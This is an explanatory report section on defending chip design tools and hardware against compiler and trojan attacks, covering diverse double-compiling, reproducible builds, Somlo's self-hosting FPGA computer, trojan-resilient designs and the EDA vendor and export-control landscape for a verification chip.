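| Stage 1: the second compiler translates the source | An honest compiler of some other size | The same honest compiler |
| Stage 2: the stage 1 compiler translates the source | 10,724 bytes | 10,724 bytes |
| Comparison of stage 2 with the suspect | Match | Mismatch |

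Recompiling the source with the suspect compiler exposes nothing, because a corrupted compiler reinserts the attack each time. The suspect compiler doesn't run in either stage of diverse double-compiling (DDC), so it cannot reinsert the attack.

Wheeler explains in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that the test does not need two different compilers to give the same output, which answers the common objection that they never do. The stage 1 compiler normally looks nothing like the suspect, and it may even run on another kind of processor. But it is built from the same source code as an honest parent, so it should translate any given program in the same way, just as two programs that add 2 and 2 both print 4 whichever compilers built them.

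### What the proof assumes

Wheeler wrote the argument in formal logic, used an automatic prover to derive each step and checked the derivation with a separate program. A match means that cA does what sA prescribes, provided that

- cT translates sP correctly
- sP describes a compiler that translates sA correctly
- the auditor has the right files, and nothing interferes with the compilations or the comparison.

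A mismatch is harder to interpret. Wheeler proved that stage2 must equal cA if cA came from the stated source and parent, the parent matches its own source, and the parent's output depends only on its input. If they differ, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the test does not identify which. The cause may be an attack, a bug or a missing detail about how the supplier built the compiler.

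Even after a match, the auditor still has to read the source code. In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled. Wheeler cites this as an example of what DDC would not typically detect.

### Wheeler's four compilers

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. One of them was known to carry a trusting-trust attack.

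| Compiler under test | Second compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TinyCC, a small C compiler | GCC, a widely used open-source compiler | Match, after Wheeler worked around two flaws in TinyCC |
| An honest Lisp compiler | GNU CLISP | Match |
| A corrupted version of that Lisp compiler | GNU CLISP | Mismatch |
| The C compiler in GCC | Intel's C compiler | Match, after Wheeler repaired the build procedure |

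The corrupted Lisp compiler could reproduce itself from clean source, much like Thompson's. Wheeler's list of differences between this compiler and the stage 2 result included code for recognising a login program, which a compiler has no good reason to contain.

The uncompromised C compilers required more work. TinyCC stored a certain type of number in 12 bytes but set only 10 of them, so the other two held arbitrary values. Another bug made TinyCC generate needlessly long instructions when it compiled itself. GCC's build procedure was supposed to rebuild everything with the new compiler, but it reused one library from the previous stage, so the result contained code from two compilers. GCC also recorded the name of the folder it was built in, so a different folder name caused a mismatch.

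Wheeler first tried to test the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux. Many attempts failed because Fedora had not recorded enough about how it built that copy, and Wheeler had to make a new one for the experiment. Auditors of a chip design tool should expect the same trouble. Their first comparison will probably fail for innocent reasons, and they may spend weeks finding out why. They can't skip that work, because dismissing a mismatch as harmless could let an attack go unnoticed.

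### When the second compiler is corrupt too

The second compiler can be malicious and still expose the attack. A compiler rigged to corrupt itself will usually compile an unrelated compiler's source without tampering. If it adds something to stage 1, the addition either has no effect on stage 2 or makes stage 2 differ from the suspect. The test misses the attack only if the second compiler produces the same corruption that the suspect contains, bit for bit.

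paulj (2010), in *Security in the 20-teens*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, objected that this only narrows the attacker. The auditor still has to assume that at least one compiler does not share the corruption, so Thompson's conclusion, that nobody can trust code they did not entirely write themselves, would stand. Wheeler replied there that evidence accumulates. An auditor who repeats the test with ten compilers forces the attacker to corrupt all ten, as well as the suspect. Other participants suggested using a compiler so old that its authors could not have known what to attack.

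These compilers may be less independent than they look. paulj pointed out that few people write compilers and that they change jobs, so one person could plant an attack in two products without breaking into either company. An old compiler is also only a file, so somebody has to vouch for its age. A later exchange on LWN (2024) raised the broader problem that an attack need not recognise any particular compiler. Executable files have standard formats, so a corrupted tool could inject code into every program it handles.

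That last point seems the most serious. If the auditor's computer had a corrupted utility like the one Malka and colleagues built, the utility could infect stage 2 just as it had infected the suspect, and the files would match. The auditor therefore needs a different operating system and a different kind of processor as well as a different compiler.

The first public use of DDC by anyone but Wheeler shows how hard this is in practice. Programmers applied it to GNU Mes, a small C compiler that can be used to build up a whole operating system. They rebuilt it on three versions of Linux and got identical files each time. But all three builds used GCC and many of the same supporting programs, and Wheeler concluded that they added only limited confidence. The programmers later added a build with TinyCC.

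In LWN's *Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC) counters "trusting trust"* (2013), Wheeler traced the dispute to two views of the problem. He thinks the danger is having to trust one thing completely with no way to check it, and that DDC removes this danger. Both sides have a point, but Wheeler's view is closer to what rival states need. Each state can choose its second compiler after the other has delivered the suspect one, or write its own and keep it secret. A state that trusts no existing compiler can start from almost nothing. *The Bootstrapping Exam* proposes translating a 280-byte program into machine code with pen and paper, and building everything else from there.

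### Rebuilding the design tool

An auditor can test a design tool in the same way, since it is also a program. Yosys, for example, is written in C++. If its distributor built it with GCC, then GCC is the parent, sP is GCC's source and sA is the source of Yosys. The auditor compiles GCC with an unrelated C++ compiler such as Clang, uses that copy of GCC to compile Yosys, and compares the result with the Yosys executable that the chip's engineers use. A match rules out the case in which a corrupted compiler produces a compromised design tool from honest source.

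The test requires a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets exactly the same file. The developers have to use fixed versions of every compiler and library, keep dates and folder names out of the result, and make sure it doesn't depend on chance events, such as which of two parallel tasks finishes first. Some large projects manage this. For example, anyone can rebuild Tails, a privacy-focused operating system, and check that the result matches the official download.

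Reproducible builds are useful even without DDC. An independent rebuild could have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the intruders altered the product while the company was building it. But if everyone rebuilds with the same corrupted compiler, the results will match and still be corrupted. Wheeler (2023) therefore treats reproducible builds and DDC as complements in *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*. The danger extends beyond old or small compilers. Skrimstad built a self-copying attack on the compiler for Go, a modern programming language in industrial use.

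The auditor also has to rebuild the outside libraries that Yosys loads, or count them as part of the tool. A rebuilt tool still has all the bugs in its source, including the kind of translation error that Solt and Razavi exploited.

### Comparing the circuits

DDC can't be applied so directly to two different synthesis tools. They almost never produce the same netlist from the same RTL, because thousands of arrangements of gates do the same job and each tool has its own rules of thumb for choosing among them. One might build the counter's xor from four NAND gates, and the other from three NAND gates and two inverters.

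Two C compilers also produce different output at stage 1. The difference disappears at stage 2 because the program they built is itself a compiler and can be used for another round of compilation. A counter can't synthesise anything, so the two netlists have no second stage in which to converge. The auditor instead has to use a miter and a solver to check whether they behave identically.

Comparing the two netlists can expose tampering that checking each one against the source would miss. If one tool uses a don't-care in the source to leak a key, its netlist will differ from the other tool's in that case. Uncompromised tools also fill in don't-cares differently, so engineers would have to investigate some harmless differences unless they had banned x from the source.

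The auditor can still compare files bit for bit if they rebuild the same tool. In Wheeler's notation, sP is now the source of Yosys, sA is the chip's RTL, and the item under test is the netlist. The auditor builds Yosys with an independent compiler, runs it on the RTL, and compares the result with the netlist the engineers used. Two uncorrupted copies of the same version, with the same settings, should produce identical files. The comparison would therefore reveal any gate that a corrupted copy added, and the auditor would not need an equivalence checker. The auditor could check a layout or a bitstream the same way.

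The tools have to be deterministic for this to work, and layout tools often use randomness. The build command for Gabriel Somlo's computer, described below, gives the place-and-route tool a random starting number, called a seed. An auditor who doesn't know the seed will get a different bitstream even if the tool hasn't been compromised. The engineers can solve this by recording the seed. Rounding is a less obvious problem. A placement program that uses decimal fractions might round them differently when built with another compiler, and then put a cell somewhere else.

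### The computer underneath and the finished chip

If a corrupted processor interferes with the design tools, rebuilding them on the same machine won't help, because every copy may go wrong in the same way. The auditor can run the tools on processors from different makers and compare their output. Wheeler also suggests using a simulated chip. An auditor could simulate a processor from its published source on another computer, run the design tools on it, and check whether a physical processor gives the same output. This would be very slow, but it needs to work only once for each design.

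All these tests compare files. Checking that a physical chip matches its design is a different problem, and Wheeler names two obstacles to it.

One obstacle is technical, because chips are harder to compare than files. Programmers can confirm that two files are the same by comparing their hashes, but *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, an essay by a designer of the secure messaging device Betrusted, points out that hardware has no hash function. Inspectors usually have to strip a chip layer by layer under an electron microscope, which destroys it. X-ray methods may eventually allow inspection without damage, though the essay describes the equipment as the size of a building. Wheeler adds that real chips have small random defects, so a very sensitive test would report differences between two good ones. Passing one chip also doesn't prove that the next chip from the same batch would pass.

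The other obstacle is legal. Contracts often keep the contents of IP cores secret, and Wheeler notes that a factory may replace the library cells shown in the design tools with its own versions, or adjust the finest wiring, without telling the designer. Inspectors would then lack a complete description to compare the chip against. States negotiating over a verification chip could demand this information in the contract, but they would still need a quick and reliable way to compare two pieces of silicon.

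### Somlo's self-hosting computer

Somlo's project combines these ideas in one computer, which runs Fedora Linux and the tools that rebuild its own bitstream. Its processor is Rocket, an open RISC-V design, and it runs on a Lattice ECP5 FPGA. The open-source library LiteX supplies the surrounding circuits. According to blog.dave.tf, Yosys handles synthesis, nextpnr handles placement and routing, and a program from Project Trellis writes the bitstream.

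Somlo (2020), in *Toward a Trustable, Self-Hosting Computer System*, sets out how to reach this point from an ordinary PC:

1. Use DDC to check the PC's C compiler.
2. Build the hardware tools with it, in versions for the PC and for the new computer.
3. Build the new computer's operating system and bitstream on the PC.
4. Start the new computer and rebuild everything on it, including the bitstream.

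Somlo calls the result a trustworthy clean room. A self-copying attack hidden in the PC's processor could in principle survive all four steps, so it would be worth also building the bitstream on a third, unrelated machine and comparing the files.

The computer is extremely slow. It runs at 50 MHz with 512 MB of memory. In Somlo's tests, an earlier version at 60 MHz scored 104 on CoreMark, a standard measure of processor speed. A 133 MHz Pentium from the 1990s scored 283, and a 2.4 GHz server processor scored 12,489.

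Somlo (2023), in *Fedora on Litex+RocketChip, Self-Hosting Demo*, recorded the machine for 4 hours and 45 minutes as it started up, installed the tools and used them to build a bitstream for its own board. The bitstream was for a small circuit that blinks four lights, not for the whole computer. The build took between 50 and 90 minutes, compared with about ten seconds on a laptop. The laptop takes half an hour to build the bitstream for the whole computer, so at the same ratio the machine would need six to eleven days, if it had enough memory. Somlo also showed that the file loaded onto the board had the same checksum as the file the machine had built, which proves where the loaded file came from. An auditor would want a comparison with a build made elsewhere, which this check does not provide.

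#### Where to aim a back door

Somlo chose an FPGA because the factory that makes one doesn't know what circuit it will hold. An ordinary processor has a privilege bit, which records whether the operating system or a less trusted program is in control. A dishonest factory can find that bit in the layout and attack it. Researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated such an attack, called A2, in 2016. They sabotaged a processor so that a particular sequence of harmless instructions gradually charges a tiny capacitor until it flips the bit.

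On an FPGA, the place-and-route tool assigns the privilege bit its location after the factory has made the chip. Somlo concludes that a dishonest factory could make the computer stop working but could not make it work against its owner while appearing normal. An FPGA is also a regular grid of identical parts, which makes it easier to inspect under a microscope.

In a 2024 forum discussion of Somlo's project, several people doubted that the risk was so limited. They argued that a processor hidden in the FPGA could search the loaded design for the privilege bit, because the gates around the bit would form a similar pattern wherever the tool placed them. Others replied that the hidden processor would need connections to nearly every wire, which would be expensive and easy to detect. But the whole design passes through the FPGA's configuration circuits as it loads, and an attacker might read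 it there. Recognising and altering the right gates would still be difficult.

The factory could also learn the layout if it made more FPGAs for a product already on sale. *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* recommends changing the seed so that the same design ends up in a different place. Each device's owner could pick and record a new seed, so that the factory couldn't predict the layout but an auditor could reproduce it.

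Other objections concern parts of the computer that the grid does not protect. The memory is a separate chip, and a malicious one could change stored data when it detects a certain pattern of requests. Somebody could also build in a kill switch triggered by an outside signal. Somlo accepts the risk of a shutdown as the lesser evil, which makes sense for a personal computer. But in a verification chip that can stop a data centre, a kill switch controlled by a rival is one of the main things the inspected state would fear.

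### What closed tools would have to disclose

To put a closed commercial tool through DDC, the auditors would need

- the complete source code of the tool and of the libraries it uses
- the source code of the compiler that built it
- the exact versions, settings and folder names used for each release
- a way to fix the seed and anything else that makes the output vary.

The source would also have to avoid features that only one compiler supports. Wheeler found that Intel's compiler could not easily build several newer versions of GCC.

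A vendor would not have to publish its code. Wheeler suggests that an organisation trusted by many users could run the test in private and publish the hashes of the source and the executable. A rival state would probably want to send its own engineers with their own compiler. Unless they could also study the source, they would learn only that the tool matches it.

For commercial synthesis tools, checking the output with an equivalence checker or asking for a certificate is probably more realistic than DDC. DDC is better suited to the checking programs. They are much smaller, and two states can insist that the programs be open source and have reproducible builds.

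### How far open tools have come

Designers can already program small FPGAs without closed tools. Kim (2026), in *Open FPGA & RISC-V Development 2026 Deep Dive*, reports complete open toolchains for the Lattice iCE40 and ECP5 and for some Gowin FPGAs. These supported chips include the one in Somlo's computer, so a simple verification device could run on such an FPGA.

Larger FPGAs are harder to use with open tools. In 2023, Somlo wanted to move to a Xilinx board with room for eight Rocket processors at more than 100 MHz, but this required Vivado, Xilinx's own software, so the computer could no longer have rebuilt itself. According to a 2025 discussion on Hacker News, open tools can now build a RISC-V system that runs Linux on a Kintex-7, one of Xilinx's 7-series FPGAs. Betrusted's designers chose a Xilinx FPGA over the ECP5 because it used a quarter to half the power, even though they then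 depended on a proprietary compiler.

Open tools can also prepare designs for manufacture, as Hickey's RISC-V processor shows. That processor is far smaller than most commercial chips, but a design of its size may be enough for a separate chip that records and signs data. The separate chip's designers would still depend on an outside process design kit, and rebuilding the tools cannot show whether the cells on the silicon match those in the library.

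## Dividing trust among tools and suppliers inside the device

The checks described so far are meant to show that each part of a chip is clean. Engineers can also assume that some part is corrupt and design the device so that that part can do little harm alone. An attacker then has to corrupt several parts, which is much harder if their suppliers have nothing in common.

### A circuit and its checker, built apart

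Electronics sometimes fail at random, so designers of reliable systems add circuits that detect errors. A predictor uses the inputs to calculate a property of the correct output, such as its parity (whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s). A checker calculates the same property from the actual output and raises an alarm if the two results differ. A parity check detects a single flipped bit, but an attacker can evade it by flipping two.

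*TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015) made the property harder to guess. In its general method, each check bit gives the parity of a random selection of the output bits. If a trojan flips outputs y1 and y2, a check bit detects the change only when its selection includes exactly one of them, which happens about half the time. With r check bits, the trojan goes undetected with a probability of about 1/2ʳ, so three bits catch 87.5% of such changes and eight catch 99.6%.

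Programmable switches, which the owner sets after manufacture, hide the selection from the factory. But the switches go in after synthesis, so a tool that handled the whole design could read the selection and plant matching changes in the circuit and its predictor. Wu and colleagues therefore split the design flow:

1. A trusted script reads the chip's RTL and writes separate RTL for the predictor and checker.
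2. Synthesis tools process the working circuit and the checking circuit separately, with retiming turned off.
3. A second trusted script gives each circuit its own area of the chip.
4. The place-and-route tool lays out each circuit while treating the other as a closed box.
5. A simple trusted script merges the two layouts into one file for the factory.

On three test designs, the split added no area and did not reduce speed compared with processing everything together. The checking circuits can add substantial overhead, as the table shows.

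| Circuit | Added area | Added power | Logic attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRISC processor, 3 check bits | 114% | 34% | 87.5% |
| OpenRISC processor, 8 check bits | 157% | 60% | 99.6% |
| Data compressor | 27% | 9% | 99.998% |
| 128-point Fourier transform | 7.4% | 7% | 99% |

The last two have less overhead because their outputs are easy to check. Decompressing data is easier than compressing it, for example, so the compressor's checker decompresses the result and compares it with the original.

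The researchers measured these detection rates by injecting random faults into a test chip or a simulation, whereas a real attacker would choose the fault. With random parity, the selection also stays the same while the chip runs, so a change that escapes once will escape every time. The 87.5% is therefore the chance of ever catching a particular change.

The split also works only if the two synthesis runs share no information. A corrupt tool could save a copy of the first job and read it during the second. The predictor also repeats much of the working circuit, so even without a copy, the tool might recognise the shared logic and alter both halves in the same way. Running the two jobs on separate computers, with tools from different vendors, would be a cheap precaution.

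TPAD assumes that the original RTL is clean, so, like an equivalence check, it cannot expose a trojan that arrived in a licensed core. It also misses trojans that leak secrets by radio or power consumption without changing any output. TPAD's alarm also needs a receiver, for which Wu and colleagues propose a separate monitor, perhaps made by a trusted factory with older technology.

### Copies from different sellers

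When a device compares the outputs of equivalent cores from two sellers, a trojan that changes one core's output causes a mismatch. With three cores, a majority vote can also keep the device running. The Boeing 777's flight computer repeats each calculation on three processors and takes a vote.

Comparing the outputs of cores from different sellers suits functions with exactly one correct output for each input, such as a cipher or a hash. It can't check a random number generator, because two uncompromised generators should produce different outputs. The cores may also take different numbers of clock cycles, so the comparing circuit has to wait for the slower one.

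Voting protects the output from tampering, but it does not stop a copy of the circuit from leaking secrets. Every copy of a signing circuit needs the signing key, so each additional seller is another that could leak it. If one synthesis tool processes all the cores together with the voter, it can corrupt the vote even if every seller is honest.

### A key that no chip holds

Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, protected the private key by dividing it among several chips. Each chip i picks a secret number xᵢ and publishes xᵢ·G, where G is an agreed point on an elliptic curve. Computing xᵢ·G is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover xᵢ from it. With three chips, the private key is x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which no chip ever holds. Adding the three published points gives the public key Y = x·G.

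A corrupt chip could wait for the others to reveal their points, then choose its own so that the total matched a key it already knew. To prevent this, the chips exchange hashes of their points before any of them reveals its point.

To sign a message, each chip sends back

sᵢ = rᵢ − xᵢ·e

where rᵢ is a random-looking number that it uses only once and e is a hash that depends on the message. The host computer adds the three results to get s = r − x·e, where r is the sum of the rᵢ, and anyone can verify the signature with Y. Two corrupt chips working together still can't find x or forge a signature, because they don't know the third share.

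The prototype was a circuit board with 120 smart-card chips in groups of three, each group combining chips from different manufacturers. A signature took about half a second whether one chip or several took part, because the chips work in parallel. Using all 40 groups, the board produced 77 signatures or 315 decryptions a second. A single group would be enough for a device that signs one report a minute.

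Even when the key is divided, malware on an authorised host could obtain signatures on false reports, because the chips sign whatever the host sends them. The malware could not steal the key. In the prototype, any one chip could also block a signature by not taking part. Mavroudis and colleagues describe an alternative in which any k of t chips can sign. It still works if t − k chips do not take part, but k corrupt chips are then enough to forge a signature.

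All the cards also ran the same program. Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge that an error in that program would remove the guarantee, no matter how varied the chips were.

### A slow chip that checks a fast one

Some states can make their own chips only with technology many years old. Such a state could run a whole calculation on one of these chips and accept the loss of speed. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) presents an alternative called Zebra, in which a fast untrusted chip, the prover, does the calculation and produces a proof that the answer is right, and a slow trusted chip, the verifier, checks the proof.

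Zebra treats the calculation as layers of additions and multiplications. The verifier starts with the claimed outputs and queries the prover about a random combination of them. The prover's replies turn a claim about the last layer into a claim about the layer before it, and this repeats back to the inputs, which the verifier has and can check itself. To hide a wrong output, the prover would have to keep its later replies consistent with that output without having the next random query in advance.

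For a calculation with d layers of G operations each, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is less than

(log |y| + 5d log G) / |F|

where |y| is the number of outputs, |F| is the number of values the arithmetic can use, and the logarithms are to base 2. With 20 layers of 16,384 operations, as many outputs, and about 2⁶¹ possible values, this is less than one in a quadrillion. It holds however much computing power the prover has.

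Proving is costly, so Zebra beats running the calculation on the trusted chip only under narrow conditions:

- The prover's manufacturing technology must be more than a decade ahead of the verifier's. Most of the comparisons used transistor generations of 7 and 350 nanometres.
- The calculation must consist mainly of additions and multiplications in modular arithmetic (where numbers wrap around at a fixed prime), with tens of thousands of operations and many in each layer.
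- Someone trusted must prepare secret data for the verifier's questions and keep delivering it. At 10,000 runs a second, a 10-terabyte drive lasts about a day. Preparing the data pays off only if a few thousand verifiers share the cost.

Within these limits the gains were modest. Zebra was two to three times better than the trusted chip alone on large number-theoretic transforms (a relative of the Fourier transform), and about twice as good on several hundred simultaneous elliptic-curve multiplications. These figures come from synthesis, simulation and a cost model; no one manufactured the chips. Even in these cases, Zebra is orders of magnitude less efficient than running the calculation on the fast chip without a proof.

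Translating comparisons, bit operations and ordinary computer integers into Zebra's form makes the calculation much larger. Zebra therefore looks like a poor match for a chip that mostly records, hashes and formats data. A state that already trusts a modern processor should use that processor instead.

Zebra also shows how a design meant to divide trust can still rely on a shared tool. Wahby and colleagues synthesised the arithmetic for both chips with one Cadence tool, which is harmless when the aim is only to estimate costs. In a real device, a corrupt tool could build a verifier that accepts false proofs from a prover it had also corrupted. The verifier would need all the checks described in earlier sections, but one verifier design can serve many different calculations, so designers need not repeat them for each one.

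### Testing the parts in a way they cannot recognise

The designs above need at least one clean chip or independent supplier. *Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) shows how to avoid this requirement. Every chip can come from the same hostile manufacturer, except for one very small trusted circuit called the master.

The method, called testing amplification, makes two common triggers unreliable: a special input and a count of runs. The master splits each input into random-looking shares for three chips, which compute the answer together without any of them receiving the real input. An attacker therefore can't send a secret code through the input. Before use, a trusted tester runs each chip a random number of times, up to t, and compares its outputs with the specification. The chip can't distinguish these tests from real work.

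Suppose a trojan counts runs and activates at a number chosen in advance. If it activates during testing, the tester catches it. The attack succeeds only if the trojan activates during the n real runs that follow. Because the attacker doesn't know when testing will stop, the chance of this is at most n/t.

The master then combines λ groups of three chips and takes a majority vote on their answers. Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers*, give the bound for the whole device as

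Pr[any wrong output in n runs] ≤ (4n/t)^⌈λ/2⌉

where ⌈λ/2⌉ is half the number of groups, rounded up. In words, the chance of failure is at most four times the ratio of real runs to tests, multiplied by itself once for each group that would have to fail. If t is 400 times n and there are five groups, the bound is 0.01³, or one in a million. Dziembowski and colleagues corrected the statement of their first theorem in 2020, so engineers should take the exact conditions from the revised paper.

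A verification chip that signs one report a minute for five years would run about 2.6 million times, which would require about a billion tests beforehand. At a thousand tests a second, the testing would take about twelve days, which seems manageable. After those 2.6 million runs, the chip would have to be retired or tested again.

Bronchain and colleagues built one group from four FPGAs, including the master, with about $120 of components. It encrypted data with AES at 2.3 megabits a second. They calculated that, after a week of testing, 13 groups could encrypt a gigabit with a failure probability of at most 2⁻⁸⁹. That figure appears to assume faster links between the chips, which they expected to raise the speed twentyfold. At the measured speed, the same formula gives about 2⁻⁵⁹, which is still tiny.

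The master needs only a few hundred gates, about a tenth of the smallest published AES circuits. People could check a circuit of that size gate by gate, so it is much safer to trust than a synthesis tool. The vote also keeps the device working if a minority of groups stop, which gives some protection against a kill switch. But the method protects only against trojans that communicate through the chip's normal inputs and outputs, and one triggered by a radio signal could evade all the tests.

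Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues later proposed a simpler version in *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*. It uses 12 unmodified copies of a circuit and a master that mostly checks whether selected copies agree. After up to T tests of each copy, a trojan will almost certainly either be detected or corrupt at most a fraction of outputs proportional to 1/T. The researchers conjecture that two copies are enough.

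In return, the guarantee is weaker. It requires that the circuit carry no information from one run to the next and that the inputs be independent of each other, but a country under inspection could influence the inputs its verification chip receives. Some wrong outputs are also unavoidable, because a trojan that misbehaves on fewer than one in T inputs, chosen at random, has a good chance of passing every test. A single wrong output might be enough to leak part of a key.

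*Provable countermeasures against Hardware Trojans* (Gałązka, 2024) presents circuits that a small fixed set of tests can check for unlimited later use. These circuits are less than 20 times the size of the originals. The proof covers attackers who tamper with the circuit but keep its original pattern of connections. A design tool that adds a trigger and a payload would not have to keep that pattern.

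### What one shared tool does to the odds

Mavroudis and colleagues estimate the benefit of using several suppliers by calculating the probability that all of them are corrupt. If each of k suppliers is corrupt with probability p, independently of the others, this probability is pᵏ. For p = 0.1 and k = 3, it is 0.001.

Now suppose that all three use the same design tool, which is corrupt with probability q and, if so, corrupts everything it processes. The attack succeeds if the tool is corrupt, or if the tool is clean and all three suppliers are corrupt:

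q + (1 − q)pᵏ

With q = 0.05, the risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051. The shared tool makes the risk about fifty times higher. A fourth supplier would lower it only from 0.0510 to 0.0501, and adding more suppliers can never bring it below q.

These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured p or q, and Bronchain and colleagues point out that there is no accepted way to estimate the chance that a component is corrupt. The formula also applies only to attacks that need every supplier. The next table uses the same values for other attacks on a device with three suppliers.

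| Attack | Corrupt suppliers needed | Risk if independent | Risk with a shared tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a key divided among three chips | All three | 0.001 | 0.051 |
| Winning a majority vote with a false answer | Any two | 0.028 | 0.077 |
| Blocking a device that needs all three chips | Any one | 0.271 | 0.307 |

The last row would worry an inspected state. Requiring every chip to take part protects the key best, but it also lets any one supplier shut the device down, and each added supplier makes a shutdown more likely. The two states would have to decide whether they are more worried about a compromised key or a shutdown.

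Chips need much more than three different brand names to be independent. Mavroudis and colleagues note that if one design house designs all the chips, dividing the key among them protects only against attacks at the factory. The same reasoning applies if the chips share a synthesis tool, cell library, licensed core or compiler. Smart-card makers that own separate factories may still use the same design software. Wahby and colleagues warn that factories might also collude, because so few can make the most advanced chips.

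Pressure from a single government would also make the suppliers less independent. If corrupting the first supplier raised the chance for each of the others from 0.1 to 0.5, the risk that all three were corrupt would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, even if they shared no tools. Suppliers under rival governments would be less exposed to such common pressure, which is one argument for pairing processors built by opposing blocs.

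Where the states can't avoid sharing a tool, checking its output helps more than adding suppliers. Suppose equivalence checks with another vendor's software would catch nine out of ten corruptions by the shared tool. The chance of an undetected corruption would then fall from 0.05 to 0.005, and the risk to the divided key from 0.051 to about 0.006.

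## Who supplies the tools and blocks, and what governments can demand

Adding suppliers cannot reduce the risk below the chance that a tool they all share is corrupt, and most chip designers share their tools. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the combined world market share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA at more than 85% and says that all advanced chips depend on their software. Chinese state media put the three companies' share of the Chinese market at more than 70% in 2025.

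Analysts counted four big vendors until Synopsys merged with Ansys, which makes simulation software. In an interview published by SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, an analyst said that existing design tools can be hard to displace, and saw more room for niche products that complement the big vendors' tools. The industry is small for one that so many others depend on. Its revenue, including licensed circuit blocks and services, was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to SEMI's *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts 5.7 Billion Dollars*.

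Basu and colleagues advise buying the synthesis tool from one company and the checker from another. With three vendors to choose from, a designer can do this and gain protection against a dishonest vendor or employee. It protects much less against the US government, which has leverage over all three vendors. That includes Siemens, a German company whose design-tool business is the former Mentor Graphics of Oregon.

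The vendors also have ties to chipmakers. In December 2025 Nvidia invested $2 billion in Synopsys and agreed to work with it to speed up chip design, according to ABI Research, a market research firm. Nvidia makes many of the AI chips that an agreement would have to cover, and Synopsys makes the equivalence checker Formality. Nvidia's small minority stake gives it no control over Synopsys's code. The joint engineering work may matter more, because people who know both the chip and the tool could help a corrupt tool recognise its target. An inspecting state would be wise not to treat the two companies as fully independent.

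### Cores and factory kits

Arm, a British company with a Japanese majority owner, is the largest seller of licensed cores, followed by Synopsys and Cadence. A designer could buy a USB controller from Synopsys, synthesise it with a Synopsys tool and check the result with Formality, another Synopsys tool. If Synopsys were dishonest, none of those steps would be an independent check on the others.

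Every design tool also relies on the factory's process design kit, which includes cell libraries and design rules. A tool vendor has to work closely with each factory to support a new process, which is one reason newcomers struggle to enter the market. In September 2025, for example, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, expanded its partnerships with all three vendors to certify their tools for its latest processes, according to ABI Research.

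The kit also limits how much protection a second tool can give. If the kit's library describes a cell falsely, a Synopsys checker and a Cadence checker will both use the false description. Even if two states bought tools from every vendor, they would still depend on one factory to describe its own cells accurately.

### The restriction of 2025 and what followed

In late May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, told the three vendors by letter that they needed licences to sell design software to China. The Bureau withdrew the requirement in early July, after the two countries agreed a trade truce.

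The restriction lasted only a few weeks, probably too short to ruin many chip projects. But it showed that the US could cut China off from all three suppliers at once without passing a new law, and that it would trade access to design tools for concessions.

Since then the two governments have kept several other restrictions suspended. In September 2025 the Bureau issued a rule extending its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, then suspended it for a year in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. China had barred exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to 16 US organisations in April 2025 and later suspended the ban. It has now matched the US extension. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S.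 entities* (2026) reports that the suspension will continue for two months from 10 November.

A chip takes much longer than two months to design. In October 2026 Synopsys's head of product management said customers now have to complete a chip's whole design process in less than a year. A design that took a full year would outlast six such extensions, and a verification chip might then have to work for many years.

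A further US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips going into data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. It also tightens the conditions under which factories can make advanced chips for designers that the US has not approved. The law firm lists no new control on design software among the rule's main changes. Chinese companies could therefore still buy the tools in late 2026, subject to the older restrictions, but they had good reason not to rely on continued access.

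### What Chinese tools can do

China's leading vendor, Empyrean Technology, has been buying companies to fill gaps in its tools. *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps* (Li, 2026) reports that it plans to take control of Easy-Logic, which specializes in the part of synthesis that simplifies logic. The price of about $33 million is little more than one day of the revenue that Synopsys expects in its 2027 financial year. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) adds that Empyrean's latest deals are also meant to fill gaps in verification and place-and-route. Both are central to digital chip design, so even the leading Chinese vendor could not yet match its American competitors in all areas.

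Other Chinese companies make tools for other stages of chip design. At the end of October 2026, Xpeedic released a new version of its software with a design kit for 3D-stacked chips and a simulator for circuits that combine light and electronics, according to 界面's *芯和半导体发布EDA2027版本，AI for EDA走向平台化* (2026).

The best evidence that Chinese chip-design tools can work together comes from Huawei. TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) reports that the company linked tools from several Chinese developers into a working chain and tested it on an actual chip project. A working chain is more convincing than a list of products because each tool has to read the previous tool's output. The report doesn't establish how fast or compact the resulting chips are compared with ones designed on American tools.

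It is harder to establish which manufacturing processes the Chinese tools support. Huawei said in March 2023 that it and its partners had developed tools for processes of 14 nanometres and larger, several generations behind the leading factories. There is little public evidence of a complete set of Chinese design tools for anything finer. Chinese vendors backed a new Huawei approach to improving chips in 2026, but analysts warned that breaking American dominance would still be far from easy (Cao, 2026, *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*).

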